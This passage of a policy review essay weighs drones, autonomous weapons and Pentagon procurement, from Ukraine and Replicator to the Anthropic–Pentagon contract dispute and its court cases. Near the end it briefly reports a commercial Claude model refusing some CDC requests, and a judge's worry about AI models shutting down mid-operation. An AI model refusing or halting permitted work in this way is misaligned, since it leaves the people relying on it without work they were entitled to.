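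Sam Winter-Levy made a related objection in *Foreign Policy* in September 2024. His review accepts that commercial technology is useful in war but denies that it has revolutionised war, though the headline ends with the word "Yet". *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, a paper from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, makes a similar case in more detail. It calls Ukraine a war of attrition in which conventional weapons matter most. It also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that casualty rates were similar to those of comparable wars in past decades and that technology had failed to break the stalemate.

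That was a reasonable reading in 2023 and early 2024, but drones now do much of the killing. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in February 2025 that small drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment losses. Pat Harrigan, an American congressman quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that cheap drones caused 80 per cent of Russian casualties. He was arguing for more drone spending, so the RUSI estimate deserves more weight. Ukraine made about 3.5 million drones in 2025 and may make seven million in 2026, while America makes 300,000 to 400,000 a year.

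Watling and Reynolds also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset, never reached their targets. Armies still need artillery and infantry, and the Lowy Institute's *Uncrewed Systems and the Transformation of U.S. Warfighting Capacity* describes drones in Ukraine as a supplement to them. The biggest change is in how soldiers can move. An army needs to gather its forces to take ground, but, as *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains, troops who gather within reach of large numbers of cheap drones get killed. They have to spread out, come together briefly to attack and then scatter again. This is a large change, and Winter-Levy's verdict looks less secure than when he wrote it.

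Cheap commercial technology has changed the war in Ukraine, but it is less clear that Silicon Valley deserves the credit. The Quincy Institute cites a *Wall Street Journal* finding that most small drones from American start-ups had failed in combat there because they were expensive, glitchy and hard to repair. The drones that did the damage came largely from Ukrainian workshops and DJI, a Chinese company. The Pentagon and Silicon Valley, which the book's subtitle is about, have played a much smaller part.

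The Quincy paper rightly notes that Ukraine may also be a poor guide to a war with China, which would be fought largely at sea and over long distances. But American forces have since had their own experience in the conflict with Iran, which Scharre (2026), a former soldier who writes on military AI, calls "the United States' first taste of a new era of warfare". He argues that cheap drones and AI help smaller states more than they help Washington, which will not have the lead it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

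### Miracle weapons and bad wars

In his Responsible Statecraft review, William Hartung, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, blames the failures in Iraq and Afghanistan on unwinnable missions. Just as worried about the next war, he argues that planners who see China as a technical problem neglect diplomacy and reassurance, and that trying to regain military dominance could set off an arms race. Better drones would not solve that problem. Shah and Kirchhoff say their goal is to deter war, but they write far more about weapons than about how to keep China from feeling threatened by those weapons.

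Hartung's second objection is historical. His reply to the *Times* essay, *The NYT Op-ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial*, lists "miracle weapons" that cost too much and achieved too little. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon built an "electronic battlefield" of sensors and communications to find enemy fighters in the jungle. General William Westmoreland thought it might be as revolutionary as the tank. The North Vietnamese got around it with decoys such as fake bridges, according to the Quincy paper. The 1991 Gulf War made precision bombing famous, but government auditors found that destroying each target took an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents did heavy damage to a high-tech army with homemade bombs.

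That last example supports Shah and Kirchhoff's case. A homemade bomb is a cheap weapon that defeats an expensive one, and a $400 drone has more in common with it than with the electronic battlefield. Russia's $20,000 Iranian drones have forced Ukraine to fire missiles costing $140,000 to $500,000 each. Hartung is more convincing when he doubts that the Pentagon can keep its own drones cheap. Supporters first promoted the F-35, now a $2 trillion programme, as a way to get better aircraft sooner and for less money.

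### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator. Led by DIU, the programme was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander in the Pacific, wanted to be able to hit 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Quincy paper said the schedule "strains credulity". Kirchhoff approved of the programme but complained that it had come more than a year into the Ukraine war and outside the normal budget cycle, so officials had to scrape together money from other programmes.

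He and Shah also thought it far too small, though their figures don't agree. They told the Council on Foreign Relations that it took about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's weapons spending. According to DroneXL, their *Times* essay gave the figure as 0.059 per cent of the defence budget, or about $500 million out of $840 billion.

| Replicator's cost | Compared with | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million (2024) | $280 billion, Kirchhoff's figure for weapons spending | 0.18% |
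| $500 million (2024) | $170 billion, the Pentagon's 2024 procurement request | 0.29% |
| $1 billion (planned for 2024 and 2025 together) | $280 billion, one year's weapons spending | 0.36% |

Replicator would have needed almost $2 billion in a single year to reach 0.7 per cent of $280 billion. The correct share is therefore probably less than half the figure Shah and Kirchhoff give, which strengthens their complaint.

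Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands by its August 2025 deadline. It failed by the standard of LaPlante's questions about quantity and production dates. It did show that the Pentagon could start buying such weapons without waiting years for a new budget line, but by then Ukraine was making millions of drones.

### Drone Dominance and a new command

The Trump administration has since gone much further. Its Drone Dominance programme, worth about a billion dollars, aims to buy small attack drones in very large numbers. The Pentagon had planned to spend roughly the same amount on Replicator over two years. The new drones resemble the piloted ones used on the Ukrainian front more than they resemble Schmidt's swarms. Travis Metz, who ran the programme, became acting director of DIU in October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of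 absence'*).

Two days earlier, on 30 September, Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon also asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, about three times its previous spending on autonomous warfare (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. defense secretary unveils new ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*). That equals almost 9 per cent of the 2024 defence budget, whereas Shah had wondered two years earlier whether the right share might be 1 per cent or 5.

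Hegseth seems to have taken the point about overnight software seriously. In a memo quoted in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* (Vincent, 2026), he says the new buying system should produce "not a particular drone, but the ability to adapt in combat". A team called Project Agincourt, led by DIU's Owen West and a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, will spend the next year trying to bring soldiers and engineers together in this way. The command needs legislation from Congress, and its target date is 1 October 2027, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

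## Should the United States build autonomous weapons, and who sets the limits?

The 2026 spending plans assume that the United States should have autonomous weapons, but many people who work on AI disagree. Their opposition first caused the Pentagon real trouble in 2018, over Project Maven.

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It hired companies, including Google, to train software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. When Google's employees learned of the contract, about 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war. Google replied that the software only flagged images for a person to review. But in June 2018 it said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

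Shah and Kirchhoff call engineers who felt this way "hopelessly naïve", in a passage that Bilal quotes. Shah dismissed the objectors as a vocal minority and told the Council on Foreign Relations that they had no connection to the project. He had sat in on some Maven meetings and said the engineers there, whom he described as Indian and Chinese immigrants, "loved it".

He is right about the numbers, since 4,000 people were about 5 per cent of the staff of Google's parent company. But engineers who had chosen to stay on a military project were unlikely to object to it. The protesters also foresaw how the military might use the software better than Google did. Their letter warned that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help launch weapons, and the Pentagon later widened Maven to support targeting.

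Google returned to military work. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to work on weapons. Shah thinks Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed attitudes in Silicon Valley, because people realised they could not take democracy and borders for granted. That may explain the shift, but it does not show that the protesters were wrong. Bilal complains that calling them naïve "dodges the real debate" about autonomous weapons and big technology companies' role in war.

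### Kirchhoff's case against a ban

Kirchhoff took up that debate more directly in July 2024, on Conversations with Tyler. While at the Pentagon, he had donated part of his salary to Human Rights Watch, one of the groups behind the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and he said people should listen to its arguments. He had also sat in White House meetings with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. Kirchhoff respected Russell as a technologist but thought he argued without any sense of the research on strategic stability, the study of what makes rival powers more or less likely to attack each other.

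His own argument has four steps:

1. A country should not give up a weapon unless it can verify that its rivals are giving it up too.
2. Inspectors can do this for nuclear weapons, which need specialised technology, and to a lesser extent for chemical and biological weapons. They cannot do it for software.
3. Rivals with equal technology can be less likely to fight. Kirchhoff says most scholars believe nuclear weapons have reduced conflict between great powers.
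4. Autonomous weapons are here to stay, so a country that decides not to pursue them will lose.

If the campaigners had managed to pause military work on AI, he concluded, "we would be even more imperiled in Ukraine today".

The campaigners wanted something narrower than that. In 2015 Russell and other AI researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They also wrote that AI could make battlefields safer in other ways, especially for civilians. Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and regulates the rest. Most of the drones in Ukraine would be legal under either proposal, because a pilot picks the target. Kirchhoff also spoke of America disarming "unilaterally", whereas both proposals are for an international agreement.

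Russell and his colleagues worry most about how cheap these weapons could become. In their letter, they pointed out that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or costly materials. They predicted that once a major power built them, others would follow, and copies would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. Russell has since stressed that piloted drones need roughly one pilot each, while a few people could launch a million drones that find their own victims. He therefore classes autonomous weapons as potential weapons of mass destruction.

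Stop Killer Robots adds the moral objection that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when it kills the wrong person. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued in response that software does not panic or seek revenge and might one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. If he turned out to be right, the moral objection would be weaker, but Russell's worry about scale would remain.

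### Could anyone check a ban?

Kirchhoff's best point is that a software update could change overnight whether a drone waits for a pilot to choose a target or chooses one itself. An inspector who examined the drone one day would therefore know little about how it would operate the next.

A treaty could restrict things that inspectors can see, though. For example, it could ban small drones that carry just enough explosive to kill one person, and require companies to report large sales of the parts. Investigators could also study wreckage and records after a suspicious attack, as chemical weapons inspectors did in Syria. These measures would not catch a careful government that kept the software ready and installed it only when a war came. But they might make the weapons much harder for militias and terrorists to get, which would address much of what Russell fears.

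Countries have also signed arms treaties that they had no good way to check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. That supports Kirchhoff, as does the more recent 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it after Russia invaded Ukraine. A ban on autonomous weapons could easily follow the same pattern, with the firmest support coming from countries that do not expect to fight.

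### Does parity keep the peace?

The nuclear comparison is much weaker. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to destroy the other even after being attacked, so that neither gains by striking first. Drones don't provide that assurance. In the same interview, Kirchhoff called them "primarily offensive dominant", meaning they favour the attacker. Yet a central argument in the research he accused Russell of neglecting is that rivals are more likely to fight when attacking is easier than defending, because each has a reason to move first. If drones do favour the attacker, two equally armed rivals could be in more danger than before.

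Tyler Cowen, the host, suggested that nuclear weapons might make wars less frequent but more intense. Kirchhoff agreed, and said he would not want everybody to have one. But almost anybody can get a cheap drone. Kirchhoff's examples of successful drone users included the Houthis, Hezbollah and Hamas. He said Hamas had used quadcopters in October 2023 to drop small charges on the generators powering Israel's border surveillance towers. Theories about a stable balance between great powers barely apply to groups like these.

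The final step of Kirchhoff's argument is partly right. Jamming pushes armies towards autonomy, and a country that refused to automate its drones at all would be at a serious disadvantage against one that did. But it does not follow that a country must build every kind of autonomous weapon or lose. The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it finds and fires at them without further human action, and few people object to that. The case for limits is strongest for small weapons that hunt people, and Kirchhoff's argument does not show that America would lose a war without such weapons.

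### How suddenly could AI shift the balance of power?

At the end of the interview, Kirchhoff said that AI was "not at all like nuclear". A country either has a nuclear bomb or does not, but he expected the differences between countries' AI to be more like the difference between an iPhone 15 and an iPhone 12. He thought that because AI would spread gradually through the commercial economy, governments would have time to adjust, and none would suddenly have an incentive to start a war. This makes his earlier analogy to nuclear weapons look even less apt.

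AI has since improved much faster than phones do. In April 2026 Anthropic, where Kirchhoff once held a policy residency, announced that it would deploy a new model called Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company had access to the model, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency was using it. A government that gets such a model a few months before its rivals could use the time to find weaknesses in their networks and fix those in its own.

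Kirchhoff may still be right that nobody will keep a lead for long. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that America's margins would "always be thin", since more than 90 per cent of the technology in one of its advanced destroyers was available globally. But when AI models improve this quickly, even a short lead can matter a lot, and governments have less time to adjust than he expected in 2024. His prediction seems more likely to hold for drones, because however good the software is, a country still has to build them and train people to use them.

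### Accidents and the temptation to fight

In his Responsible Statecraft review, Hartung accepts that the military should replace equipment that no longer does its job, but he objects to building an arsenal in which AI controls aircraft, tanks and ships with as few crew as possible. He warns that software failures could cause catastrophic accidents, and that leaders might be more tempted to go to war if they risked fewer of their own people.

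Hartung gives no examples of such accidents, but two happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The Patriot's human operators had only moments to question the system's identification. A fully autonomous weapon would remove even that chance to catch a mistake, and if many weapons ran the same faulty software, they could all make the same mistake at once.

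Kirchhoff shares some of this worry. When the Council on Foreign Relations host asked whether the military might end up with a way of fighting it could not control well, he called it "very much an open question". He said people will have to plan in advance how autonomous systems should behave when jamming cuts communications. He recalled the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when American ships reported a North Vietnamese attack that almost certainly never happened and Congress responded by authorising force in Vietnam. People made that mistake without AI, but hours passed before American aircraft struck back. Autonomous systems facing each other might start shooting within seconds.

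The evidence for Hartung's other warning is less clear. Remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles already let leaders attack without risking a crew, so autonomy would add to an existing temptation. Russia and Ukraine have lost enormous numbers of soldiers in a war in which both sides use drones heavily. An autonomous force might make a small strike easier to order, but that strike could still lead to a larger war.

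### American rules and the war with Iran

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The directive, which the Biden administration revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing and, for many new systems, a review by senior officials. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. In 2021, DIU added its own Responsible AI Guidelines, with questions for its contractors to work through as they planned, built and deployed their systems.

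Pete Hegseth took a different tone in his January 2026 AI strategy, which has a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", quoted in an order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He told officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Such a clause removes the company's own restrictions, so only the law limits what the military may do. The Pentagon's directive on human judgement gives limited reassurance, because the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

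The war with Iran soon showed how much weight the Pentagon puts on having a person involved. The military acknowledged using AI in the conflict but said that humans made the final calls, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By that account, the AI supported human decisions, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But the Patriot operators also made the final calls, and how much the distinction protects civilians depends on how long the person has to look at each target and whether they can see the evidence behind the software's suggestion.

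### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Emil Michael, who was also running DIU at the time, negotiated for the Pentagon.

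Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that mistakes could have grave consequences. The company argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

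Hegseth answered that no supplier should have a veto over the military. Michael said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which would be a dreadful arrangement in the middle of a battle. But the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the immediate dispute was about who had the right to decide.

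"Veto" overstates the power Anthropic had. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and could not alter Claude or shut it down after delivery. Still, Hegseth had a reasonable point that a company's terms of service are an odd place to settle how a country fights. Congress could instead write limits into law, which would bind every supplier and defence secretary.

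On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to compel Anthropic, but the government penalised the company heavily for refusing, which makes Bilal's comparison between the book's programme and China's military-civil fusion look stronger.

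Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei a day after Hegseth had formally named the company a security risk, telling him "we are very close here". She accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from somebody else.

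The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That worry has some basis, because in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this and the military used a different version. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

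Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of Google and OpenAI, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Support from the former secretaries and officers would have surprised anyone who remembered the Maven protest. Supporting the company in court does not necessarily mean opposing autonomous weapons, but the officers' support is hard to dismiss as the naïveté of engineers.

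On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.
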